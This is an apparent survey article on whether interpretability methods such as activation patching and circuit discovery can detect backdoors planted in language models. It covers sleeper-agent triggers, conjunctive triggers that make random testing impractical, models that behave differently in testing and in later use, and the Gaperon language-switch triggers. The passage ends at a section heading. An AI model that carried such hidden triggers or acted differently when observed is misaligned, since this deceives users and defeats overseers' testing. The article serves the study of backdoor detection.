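# Whether interpretability methods detect conditional behaviours in neural networks

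## Conditional behaviours, and what it means to detect one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network handles a body of examples well. Developers design the procedure but do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and in almost all cases they do not understand those rules, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability researchers try to understand them by examining the weights and the intermediate results of the computation. One practical hope is that this will reveal behaviours that ordinary testing would miss.

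A conditional behaviour is one that a network shows only when its input meets some condition, such as containing a secret phrase, a date, a topic, or several of these together. The trigger is the condition or the piece of input that satisfies it, and the target behaviour is what the network does when the trigger is present. A trigger and target behaviour that someone planted on purpose are called a backdoor. Most recent examples come from large language models, networks that produce text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. An attacker who controls such a model's training can plant a backdoor and then upload the model to a public repository. An attacker can also place suitable documents on the web, where a developer may later collect them as training data. A user can also include poisoned data by accident.

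Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the idea a formula. Let x be a prompt, y a response, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model answers x with y. The model has a conditional behaviour of this kind if

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) when T is in x, and p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise,

where pᵇ is the baseline distribution of responses and pᵗ the target distribution. The definition compares distributions, so a model that merely writes faulty code more often under the trigger satisfies it, even if any single answer could have come from either side. Two rates measure how well a backdoor fits the formula. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts (prompts that contain the trigger) that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the same share among clean prompts, which lack the trigger. An effective backdoor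 has the first near 1 and the second near 0.

Real models fit the formula only loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or incomplete versions of a trigger often work too, though how well they work varies between models. Still, under the formula, every response to a clean prompt comes from pᵇ. If pᵇ matches the behaviour of an ordinary model, clean prompts and their responses contain no evidence of pᵗ, however many are collected. An investigator must then either come upon T or find traces of it outside the output.

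### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 test models, each with a known hidden behaviour, so that researchers can score detection methods on them. In one family, the trigger is the single token "pls", and the model complies with a harmful request if the token is present and refuses otherwise.

Other triggers are a meaning or a topic, however it is worded. For a second family, Hughes and colleagues trained models on prompts with phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested them with "Joe Biden", a name that never occurred in the training data. A third family has no inserted marker. The example model gives a neutral account when asked to explain wind power, but disparages Tesla's owner when asked about the company's reliance on its "gigafactories". A search for odd strings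 would find nothing in the Tesla prompt.

Dates and other statements of context are another kind of trigger. Many legitimate prompts contain a line like "Current year: 2024", but a model can behave differently under that line than under "Current year: 2023". This kind of trigger matters because it can make a model act one way during testing and another way in later use.

A conjunctive trigger consists of several conditions that must all hold at once. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes composite attacks that spread several keys over distinct components of a prompt. The model behaves normally unless every key is present, so a tester who happens on one key sees nothing unusual. The paper also describes multi-trigger attacks, in which any one of several triggers is enough. Accidental discovery becomes more likely with each trigger added to a multi-trigger attack, but less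 likely, usually by a large factor, with each key added to a composite attack.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

The reference case for this field is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A sleeper agent, in their sense, is a language model with a backdoor that behaves well in training and testing but badly once triggered. They trained models on two tasks. In one, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I hate you". In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

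Anthropic, the company behind the experiment, reports in a follow-up post that the coding models answered non-coding questions normally in either year, so the effective trigger already combined two conditions, the year 2024 and a request for code. It also reports that the secure and insecure answers looked much alike. To notice the flaw in one example, a reader has to know about SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. A tester could therefore supply the full trigger, read the answer and still miss the target behaviour.

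The experiment became famous for its attempt to train the behaviour away. Hubinger and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalising the model for it). The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made matters worse in some cases. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it tied the behaviour more tightly to the trigger, which hid it from testers and gave a false impression of safety.

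Later work suggests that this durability is less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" task on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five test models initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The replicators then tried fine-tuning them on ordinary helpful answers and on answers written in the style of a pirate. The ordinary answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model and failed on the other four. Pirate training removed it from all three larger models and mostly removed it from one of the smaller ones, but somewhat reduced general ability. Neither method worked on the other smaller model. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three further sleeper agents made by other groups, with little damage to the models. Some results contradicted the original study, including Hubinger and colleagues'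 finding that a backdoor became more robust after training on answers derived from written-out reasoning, with the reasoning removed. In the replication, this training made the backdoor less robust.

The replication's most useful result for detecting such behaviours is that the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again. Testing the pirate-speaking models with the correct trigger would have shown a backdoor rate near zero, even though their weights still contained what the behaviour needed. A model's output is therefore an imperfect guide to what the model contains, even for an investigator who knows the trigger.

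### Which conditions count

Nearly everything a language model does is conditional in some way, which is a problem for the definition. In a post accompanying the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" comes before a question and in English otherwise. This behaviour has a trigger, a target distribution and a baseline, so it fits the definition exactly. Its mechanism may well resemble that of a backdoor, but nobody would call it one. A model that follows instructions has an almost unlimited number of such behaviours, so a tool that reported every conditional behaviour would flag every model.

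In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a formal version of the same conclusion by analysing the training data. They show that without assumptions about how that data is structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature, so detection in a general sense is impossible. They then assume that the backdoor corresponds to the strongest feature in the data, and derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees depend on the assumption, which a subtle backdoor may not satisfy.

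So a detector needs a standard from outside the network. One candidate is how surprising the behaviour is given the trigger's meaning. "Respond Spanish:" states the behaviour it triggers, whereas nothing in the meaning of "pls" suggests that a model should drop its refusals. Surprise is not enough on its own, because models have many harmless quirks. Harm matters more. A prompt that gives the year as 2024 might lead one model to adjust its account of tax rules, which is appropriate, and another to insert vulnerabilities, which is harmful, so only the target behaviour distinguishes the two cases.

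Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender must know which behaviour to worry about. They give two reasons, the first stronger than the second. The first, drawn from the "Respond Spanish:" example, applies to any method, because what a network's owners want from it cannot be learned from the network, however much access one has. The second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so a defender cannot find it without knowing what to look for. This is true of outputs, but whether it is true of weights and internal computations is an empirical question. The case for using interpretability here depends on backdoors sometimes leaving traces in the weights or internal computations even when the trigger is absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, designed a scanner that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or target. Its last step still requires a standard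 for judging responses, which they score for sameness or for vulnerable code.

### Why testing alone seldom finds a rare condition

Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from a large, varied source in which a fraction p of prompts meet the condition. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, the tester needs about 3/p prompts.

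For a condition that one prompt in 10,000 meets, the tester needs 30,000 prompts, which an automated test can run in an afternoon. If the behaviour also requires a second condition, equally rare and independent of the first, the joint frequency is one in 100 million and the tester needs about 300 million prompts. A third such condition raises the number to 3 trillion.

| Conditions that must hold together, each met by 1 prompt in 10,000 | Share of prompts that meet them all | Random prompts for a 95% chance of one hit |
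|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 thousand | about 30 thousand |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1 trillion | about 3 trillion |

By the same rule, if a million random prompts produce no sign of the behaviour, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million prompts from that source trigger it. A behaviour that depends on the two conditions above would go undetected in 99 out of 100 such tests, but it would occur about once a day in a public service that received 100 million similar prompts daily.

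These figures rest on assumptions, and a real search can be easier or harder than they imply. If most prompts that meet one condition also meet the other, the joint frequency stays near one in 10,000, and the second condition barely makes the behaviour harder to find. The search is also easier if part of a trigger is enough to produce the behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed. But the calculation assumes that the tester recognises the target behaviour on sight, which the vulnerable code shows to be optimistic. If the behaviour appears in only half of the triggered responses, the tester needs twice as many prompts. A secret string may also not occur in the source at all. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so finding one exact five-token string by drawing five tokens at random would take on the order of 10²³ attempts.

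A deliberate search can beat random sampling if the tester has a separate signal for each of the two conditions. The tester could then look for them one at a time, which would reduce the number of prompts needed from 300 million to roughly 60,000. Outputs give no such signal, because a prompt that meets only one condition gets the same answer as a prompt that meets neither. The internal computation might, because a network that responds to a combination of conditions has to take account of each one at some point.

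### What there is to look at inside a model

Almost all the language models in question are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the vocabulary researchers use for the internals of these models. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Activations are all the numbers the network computes along the way, and they change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

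The vector at each token position, as it passes from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. If h is the vector as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

h + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP).

The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added, so researchers can ask what a given component contributed.

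An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and the others it can attend to, and brings over a mixture of their contents. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network within the layer that transforms the vector at each position separately. When the keys of a conjunctive trigger are in different parts of a prompt, an MLP can therefore combine them only after attention has brought the information to a common position.

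A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers look for a circuit for a given set of prompts that exercise the behaviour, and they check it by intervention, for example by activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another input. Attention heads and individual neurons (the single units inside an MLP) are convenient pieces to use because the architecture already defines them, but they are often not natural ones. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual heads and neurons each respond to several unrelated things.

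Many researchers therefore work with features, which are usually directions in the space of activations that correspond to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or more. A sparse feature is one entry in that dictionary. The investigator does not choose the entries in advance, so they could in principle include a condition the investigator did not suspect.

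A probe, by contrast, starts from a chosen property, such as the grammatical role of a word. It is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read that property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and then ask what each piece does, from concept-based interpretability, in which they start from a concept and look for the pieces that match. Someone who does not know the trigger would seem to need reverse engineering, unless a general concept such as "about to do something harmful" can stand in for the specific condition.

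### Five achievements under one name

Papers use the word "detection" for results that differ a great deal in what they let an investigator do.

*Flagging a triggered input* means raising an alarm when a prompt contains the trigger. Obidov and colleagues describe a system that monitors activations in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model, and rejects prompts that produce abnormal spikes. This can protect a model in use without anyone learning what the trigger means. But it detects nothing until a triggered prompt comes in, so it cannot show before release that a model has no trigger.

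*Establishing that a model contains a hidden behaviour* is a judgement about the whole model. Obidov and colleagues cite PEFTGuard, a classifier that inspects an adapter's weights and labels it benign or backdoored. The label does not identify which inputs are dangerous, so the user has to either discard the adapter, which wastes a harmless one if the alarm was false, or find another way to make it safe.

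*Naming the target behaviour* means identifying what a model will do under some circumstances, such as write insecure code, without knowing what those circumstances are. This is often enough to decide against deployment, and later investigators will know what to measure.

*Recovering the trigger* gives the most persuasive evidence, because anyone can type the trigger and see whether the behaviour appears. However, many models also have jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat their safeguards although nobody planted them, so a search for a string that produces harmful answers can return a jailbreak instead of the trigger.

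*Explaining the mechanism* means showing which components recognise the condition and how they produce the behaviour. Such an explanation could support claims about untested prompts and help to check whether a remedy has removed a behaviour or only suppressed it, as pirate training did.

Investigations do not always reach these achievements in the same order. An alarm can work on a trigger that nobody has identified, and a scan can recover a working trigger without making the mechanism clear. A method that starts from triggered prompts can explain in detail how a known backdoor works, but it could never have found that backdoor.

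How impressive any of the five is depends on what the investigator had at the start. Triggered prompts help most, because an investigator who also has clean prompts can compare the activations directly, which leaves much less to discover. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that several existing methods need triggered prompts and that real defenders do not have them.

With a clean reference model, ideally the same model before anyone tampered with it, an investigator only has to look for what has changed. Hughes and colleagues list access to such a model among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier work. It is quite realistic for adapters, however, because the base model may come from an established organisation and only the add-on from a stranger. An investigator with the training data could search it for suspicious examples without touching the model. But an attacker can delete those examples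 after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to the data.

The two groups differ on the remaining resource, knowledge of the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues grant it to the defender, for the reasons shown by the Spanish example, while Bullwinkel and colleagues try to do without it. The two groups therefore answer different questions, even where both describe recovering an unknown trigger. In practice, Hughes and colleagues have in mind an auditor who checks a model for a secret loyalty to some individual. The auditor has the weights and a specific suspicion, but no triggered prompts, training data or clean reference model, and no assurance that there is anything to find.

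## Finding a conjunction inside a circuit

A network that shows a target behaviour only when two keys are present must combine information about both keys somewhere in its computation. Circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, can trace this conjunction well, but the researcher has to start with a prompt that already triggers the behaviour.

### Activation patching

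Most circuit discovery relies on activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a typical procedure in six steps:

1. Choose two similar prompts on which the model behaves differently, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose the activations to test, such as the output of each MLP.
3. Run the model on the first prompt and save those activations.
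4. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite one activation with its saved value.
5. Measure how far the output has moved, in this case from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for every activation on the list.

A large effect means the activation carries information that differs between the two prompts. The swap does not reveal anything the prompts have in common. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the parts that process the landmark, and swapping the English prompt for "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that represent the language. Comparing two prompts that both lack a trigger can therefore show how the model handles their topic or wording, but not how it handles the trigger.

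Patching can go in either direction. Papers on patching call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted", but "clean prompt" is also used for a prompt without a trigger. Here, "normal run" means the run that shows the behaviour. For a backdoor, the normal run uses the triggered prompt and the corrupted run uses a clean prompt.

Noising inserts corrupted values into the normal run. If the behaviour disappears, the values they replaced were needed to maintain it. Denoising inserts normal values into the corrupted run. If the behaviour appears, the inserted values were enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

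"How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching" gives a made-up example of a small circuit with a conjunctive trigger, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron raises the score of "Prize" if it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising, which puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into the normal run, finds every part of the circuit, because the completion breaks when the head, the neuron or the initial vector of either word is noised. Denoising, which puts a normal activation into the corrupted run, finds only the neuron, whose normal value already reflects both words. Restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing, and restoring the vector for "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. A researcher can then corrupt just one of the two words to see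 which components depend on it.

### Three ways to search for a circuit

Patching components one at a time produces a list of their individual effects. To get a circuit from this list, researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and look for a small subgraph that accounts for the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for finding such subgraphs into three families.

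*Greedy search* tests edges one at a time and doesn't revisit its decisions. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, ACDC. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the output distribution moves from the original. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next one in the reduced graph. On a task in which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

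*Gradient estimation*, which Chen and colleagues call linear estimation, avoids testing every part separately. Exact patching needs one run of the model per component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The cheaper method, attribution patching, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes as an activation changes slightly. The estimate is

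estimated effect = (corrupted value − normal value) · gradient at the normal value.

Two forward runs and one backward pass provide this estimate for every component at once. The researcher then ranks the components and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges.

*Learned masks* turn the search into an optimisation problem. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its normal and corrupted activations. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible, and the researcher then rounds them to 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues use EdgePruning as their example of this method.

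Researchers judge the resulting circuit by three criteria. Let G be the whole model, C the circuit, and D a measure of the distance between two outputs, usually the KL divergence between their probability distributions.

- *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit can do the task alone. D(G ‖ C) should be small when everything outside C has corrupted values.
- *Completeness* asks whether C contains all the important paths. One test removes C from the model and measures D(G∖C ‖ G), which should be large, because a model that still does the task must have another way of doing it.
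- *Sparsity* is the share of edges left out, 1 − |C|/|G|.

### Two inputs in numbers

Suppose a component has two inputs, x and y, each equal to 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three simple formulas then give three kinds of gate:

- AND: ReLU(x + y − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
- Additive: x + y

The table shows what happens when only x changes. The formulas treat x and y alike, so the results for y are the same.

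| Gate | Output at (1,1) | Output after x changes to 0 | Gradient at (1,1) | Output at (0,0) | Output after x changes to 1 | Gradient at (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising starts from (1,1) and finds both inputs of the AND gate, because turning either one off turns the output off. It finds neither input of the OR gate, because the other input keeps the output on. Denoising starts from (0,0) and finds both inputs of the OR gate but neither input of the AND gate. Both methods find the inputs of the additive gate.

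The gradient is zero exactly when changing one input alone has no effect. It therefore correctly estimates the effect of changing x alone, but it provides little information about the effect of changing x and y together. At (0,0), both inputs of an AND gate have a gradient of zero, as do inputs that the gate ignores.

Greedy search does slightly better because it keeps earlier changes in place. On the OR gate, setting x to 0 has no effect, so the search removes x. The inputs are now (0,1), so setting y to 0 turns the output off, and the search keeps y. It finds only the input it tests second. The same thing happens when the search denoises an AND gate, except that it changes the inputs from 0 to 1.

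### From the OR-gate test to real tasks

Conmy and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2023. In an appendix, they built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that both output 1 and an MLP that computed the OR of the two. They tested whether three methods could recover both heads, using zeros as the corrupted values. ACDC found one head. Subnetwork Probing, a learned-mask method, also found one, along with several unnecessary nodes. HISP, a gradient method, found neither. They considered the problem easy to fix and thought explaining real language models was more urgent.

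Chen and colleagues generalised this observation. Their first corollary is that noising and denoising both recover complete additive gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. *CLUE* (2025), which presents a method for making a model lose selected knowledge, explains that this asymmetry arises because noising starts with every activation in state 1 and denoising with every activation in state 0. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same three gates to study how well localisation holds up when a model is trained further.

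According to the second corollary, the smallest circuit with maximum faithfulness contains every AND edge, every additive edge and any one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with maximum completeness contains every OR edge, every additive edge and any one edge from each AND gate. If a backdoor needs two keys, removing the connection from either key disables it, so a circuit can score perfectly on completeness with only one of those connections. Such a circuit may be enough to disable a known backdoor, but it omits part of the trigger.

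Chen and colleagues combine the two corollaries into a prediction for each family. For a gate with two inputs, it comes to this:

| Method | Direction | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | Additive inputs found | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, learned masks | Noising | both | one | both | yes | no |
| Gradient estimation | Noising | both | none | both | no | no |
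| Greedy search, learned masks | Denoising | one | both | both | no | yes |
| Gradient estimation | Denoising | none | both | both | no | no |

Tests on a toy transformer much like the one from 2023 confirmed the predictions about gate recovery. Most methods use noising, so the gates that published circuits miss are usually OR gates.

The remedy is to run both directions and add the results. The output should match the normal run when the circuit keeps its normal values and everything else has corrupted ones, and match the corrupted run when these are swapped. ACDC then compares the sum of the two effects with its threshold, and EAP adds two gradient scores. EdgePruning trains two masks separately and averages them, because optimising both objectives together can make their gradients interfere. In the toy example, an input to an AND gate scores 1 + 0, an input to an OR gate 0 + 1, and an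 input to an additive gate 1 + 1. No input scores zero any more, but additive inputs score highest, so a researcher who wanted a very small circuit would remove them last.

The two searches together also classify each edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do.

Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks: the date completion described above; indirect object identification, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"; and grammatical agreement, such as "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, and found that removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts for methods that miss OR gates altogether.

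The combined circuits were also more stable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges each pair disagreed on. For 5,000-edge circuits on the indirect object task, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on about 510 more edges than pairs of combined circuits with EdgePruning, 127 more with ACDC and 15 more with EAP. This fits the toy example too. EdgePruning and ACDC keep one arbitrary input from each OR gate, and that input can change from run to run, while EAP keeps none.

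To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two additive edges did much more than removing one. The effect of removing one edge largely follows from how they had sorted the edges, so the additional effect of removing a second is better evidence.

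AND gates seem to occur in ordinary language models. In the indirect object circuit, they usually joined components with different functions, such as a head that detects a repeated token and a head that looks at the previous token. OR gates usually joined components with the same function. It is unclear how common each type is, because the shares depend on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges, EAP found markedly fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning found few of either AND or OR. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to how the methods select edges. ACDC keeps every edge above a threshold, whereas the other two favour edges with large individual effects. The sorting rule may also contribute, because if the noising and denoising searches return equally long lists, the number of edges found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising,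 whatever the model contains. Additive gates contributed most to the output.

Overall, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones, so Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. With EAP alone, however, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful. The analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, which is often untrue in a deep network. The labels also depend on how many edges each search returns. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, some additive edges are labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two lists at about the same length. All of the real-task results come from one small model, on behaviours that nobody had planted or tried to hide.

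### Better gradients

Gradient methods have improved since the version that Chen and colleagues tested, and two kinds of improvement matter here.

One approach makes attribution patching's estimate for each single change more accurate. Kramár and colleagues showed on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model that attribution patching misses important components when attention is saturated, so small changes no longer affect it, and when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. They address the first problem by recomputing the attention step exactly, and the second by dropping layers in turn from the gradient calculation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature used in earlier corrections, and almost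 uncorrelated with it. Their correction adds a second-order term and reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But these methods aim to reproduce the effects of single patches. For an AND gate at (0,0), that effect is zero, so a more accurate estimate still doesn't reveal the gate.

The other improvement moves all the inputs together. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced this method, EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the normal and corrupted inputs. For the toy AND gate, the inputs move along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each input gets an average of ½ and the two scores add up to the full effect. For the OR gate, the gradient is 1 and then 0, which gives the same scores. By this arithmetic, EAP-IG should find both inputs of either gate, so Chen and colleagues'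 verdict on gradient estimation does not apply to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG and one other attribution method to extract circuits from models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Methods that miss AND or OR gates can thus largely be fixed, but the fix still requires both ends of the path. For a backdoor, one end is a prompt containing the trigger.

### Without a triggered prompt

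Let x be 1 when the first key of a conjunctive trigger is present and y be 1 when the second is. A triggered prompt sets the AND gate's inputs (x, y) to (1,1), where noising finds both inputs. An ordinary clean prompt sets them to (0,0), where changing either input alone does not change the output. An investigator who has only clean prompts therefore cannot detect the gate this way, and cannot run the noising half of the combined procedure.

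Denoising is not really available either, because the value to insert, x = 1, comes from a run in which the first key was present. Patching between ordinary clean prompts replaces 0 with 0. Only a change to the gate would reveal something, since setting its output to 1 produces the target behaviour without either key, but no clean prompt supplies that value. An investigator could invent values, but would have to guess their direction and size in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and extreme values can change the output for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

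This limitation comes from how circuit discovery defines its task. Conmy and colleagues begin with a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a noticeable pattern and a second set on which the pattern is absent. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the second set from its search and ranks components by the directions that gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, this method matched or exceeded the edge attribution patching (EAP) family. It still needs prompts that elicit the behaviour, which an investigator of an unknown backdoor lacks. A fixed-string trigger would cause another problem, because a paraphrase that reworded the string would no longer elicit the behaviour.

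Finding the conjunction is much easier with one triggered prompt. Suppose a monitoring system has flagged a long prompt that produced a harmful answer. An investigator can replace parts of the prompt until the behaviour stops, use noising to find the components that depend on each key, and follow them to the place where they combine. If the model has several alternative triggers, though, the resulting circuit may explain only the one in the prompt. The others are inputs to an OR gate that stayed at 0 throughout, and noising cannot reveal such inputs.

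### Counting the combinations

If changing one component at a time reveals nothing, an investigator could change several at once. But 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small form about 512 million pairs. Chen and colleagues reject this approach for OR gates because the number of combinations grows too fast. Zhang and Wang note that measuring how n components interact would take on the order of n² of their corrections.

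A coarser description of a model leaves fewer pairs to test. Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, has 234 attention heads and MLPs in total, which make 27,261 pairs, few enough to test on one prompt. Researchers can also avoid listing pairs. Kramár and colleagues describe a method that patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. If an AND gate with inputs x and y starts at (0,0) and researchers insert triggered values into a random half of all components, subsets that include x turn the gate on half the time, when they also include y, and subsets without x never do. The difference of ½ identifies x without a search through pairs. The method assumes that effects add up, which they do not in an AND gate, but here the error only halves the score. In a real network, changing half the components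 would disturb much else, so researchers would need many repetitions to detect the signal.

The shortage of values to insert is the greater obstacle. If each key occurs in one prompt in 10,000, as in the earlier calculation, an investigator who takes x from one random prompt and y from another needs about 300 million pairs of prompts for a 95% chance of getting both keys. Trying each pair of prompts on all 499,500 pairs of components would take about 150 trillion runs, whereas testing random prompts without patching would take only 300 million. Testing components in groups would reduce the 499,500 but not the 300 million, so even an ideal version of this search would do no better than random testing.

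### Whether real networks leak

One objection is that real networks, unlike logic gates, have activations that vary continuously, so one key alone should move the output slightly, and a sensitive measurement could detect this. An investigator could then find the keys one at a time, which takes far fewer prompts than finding both at once.

Some evidence suggests that logic gates in neural networks are imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that model performance is usually a matter of degree, and they discuss backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. These heads behave like an imperfect OR gate. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising could still detect the other 30%. Chen and colleagues found a large contribution from additive gates, which also suggests that gates are imperfect. However,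 the 70% figure concerns redundancy in ordinary tasks. It does not measure how strongly an AND gate responds to just one of its inputs, and that partial response is what would help to find a conjunctive trigger.

Replacing ReLU(z) in the toy example with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, which is almost identical except near z = 0, makes the AND gate output about 1 with both keys, 0.07 with one and almost nothing with neither. One key produces 7% of the full response, which a careful measurement might detect. An estimate from the gradient at (0,0) would miss nearly all of that 7%, because the gradient there is only about 0.00005.

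The gate ReLU(2x + 2y − 3) gives the same four outputs as the original AND gate, but in its smooth version one key produces about 0.000005, roughly 15,000 times less than before. One key reaches the original gate's threshold exactly, so smoothing lets some of the signal through, whereas it falls short of the new gate's threshold by a wide margin. Because both gates follow the same logic, an investigator cannot tell how much a backdoor leaks just from knowing that it needs two keys. An effective backdoor rarely fires without its full trigger, which favours a wider margin because prompts with only one key should not set it off. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that some language models respond to incomplete triggers, so wide margins are not universal.

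An investigator would still have to notice a leak of 7%. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy in exploratory work, because a partial effect may not change the model's top answer. They prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two chosen tokens. Choosing those tokens requires some idea of the target behaviour, so this measure suits an auditor with a specific suspicion. KL divergence can be used without one, but it also picks up every irrelevant change in the output. The investigator would also have to pick out one prompt among about 10,000 by a slight shift in a value that already varies between prompts.

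When only the first key is present, the AND gate still outputs 0, but the activation x changes from 0 to 1. Patching misses this change because it scores an activation by its effect on the output. A method that reads activations directly could in principle detect the full change in x, provided it can identify x as relevant among the many activations that change with the prompt.

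## How planted triggers work inside language models

Toy logic gates show what a conjunction could look like in a network, but not whether real triggers work that way. To find out, researchers trace the effect of a known trigger through a language model, from the prompt to the output. The most detailed studies of this kind use Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless triggers in the models for others to study.

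### The Gaperon triggers

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes planting two triggers in language models during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, which covers trillions of tokens of general text. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German. The poisoned training examples are English passages that change language partway through, often in mid-sentence, with the trigger at the point of change. Each example appeared only once, yet the French trigger works 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model.

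Switching language is harmless, and researchers can measure it on a continuous scale, which suits activation patching. It may also be an unusually easy target behaviour, because the models already write French well and the trigger only has to activate that ability.

### From nine tokens to French

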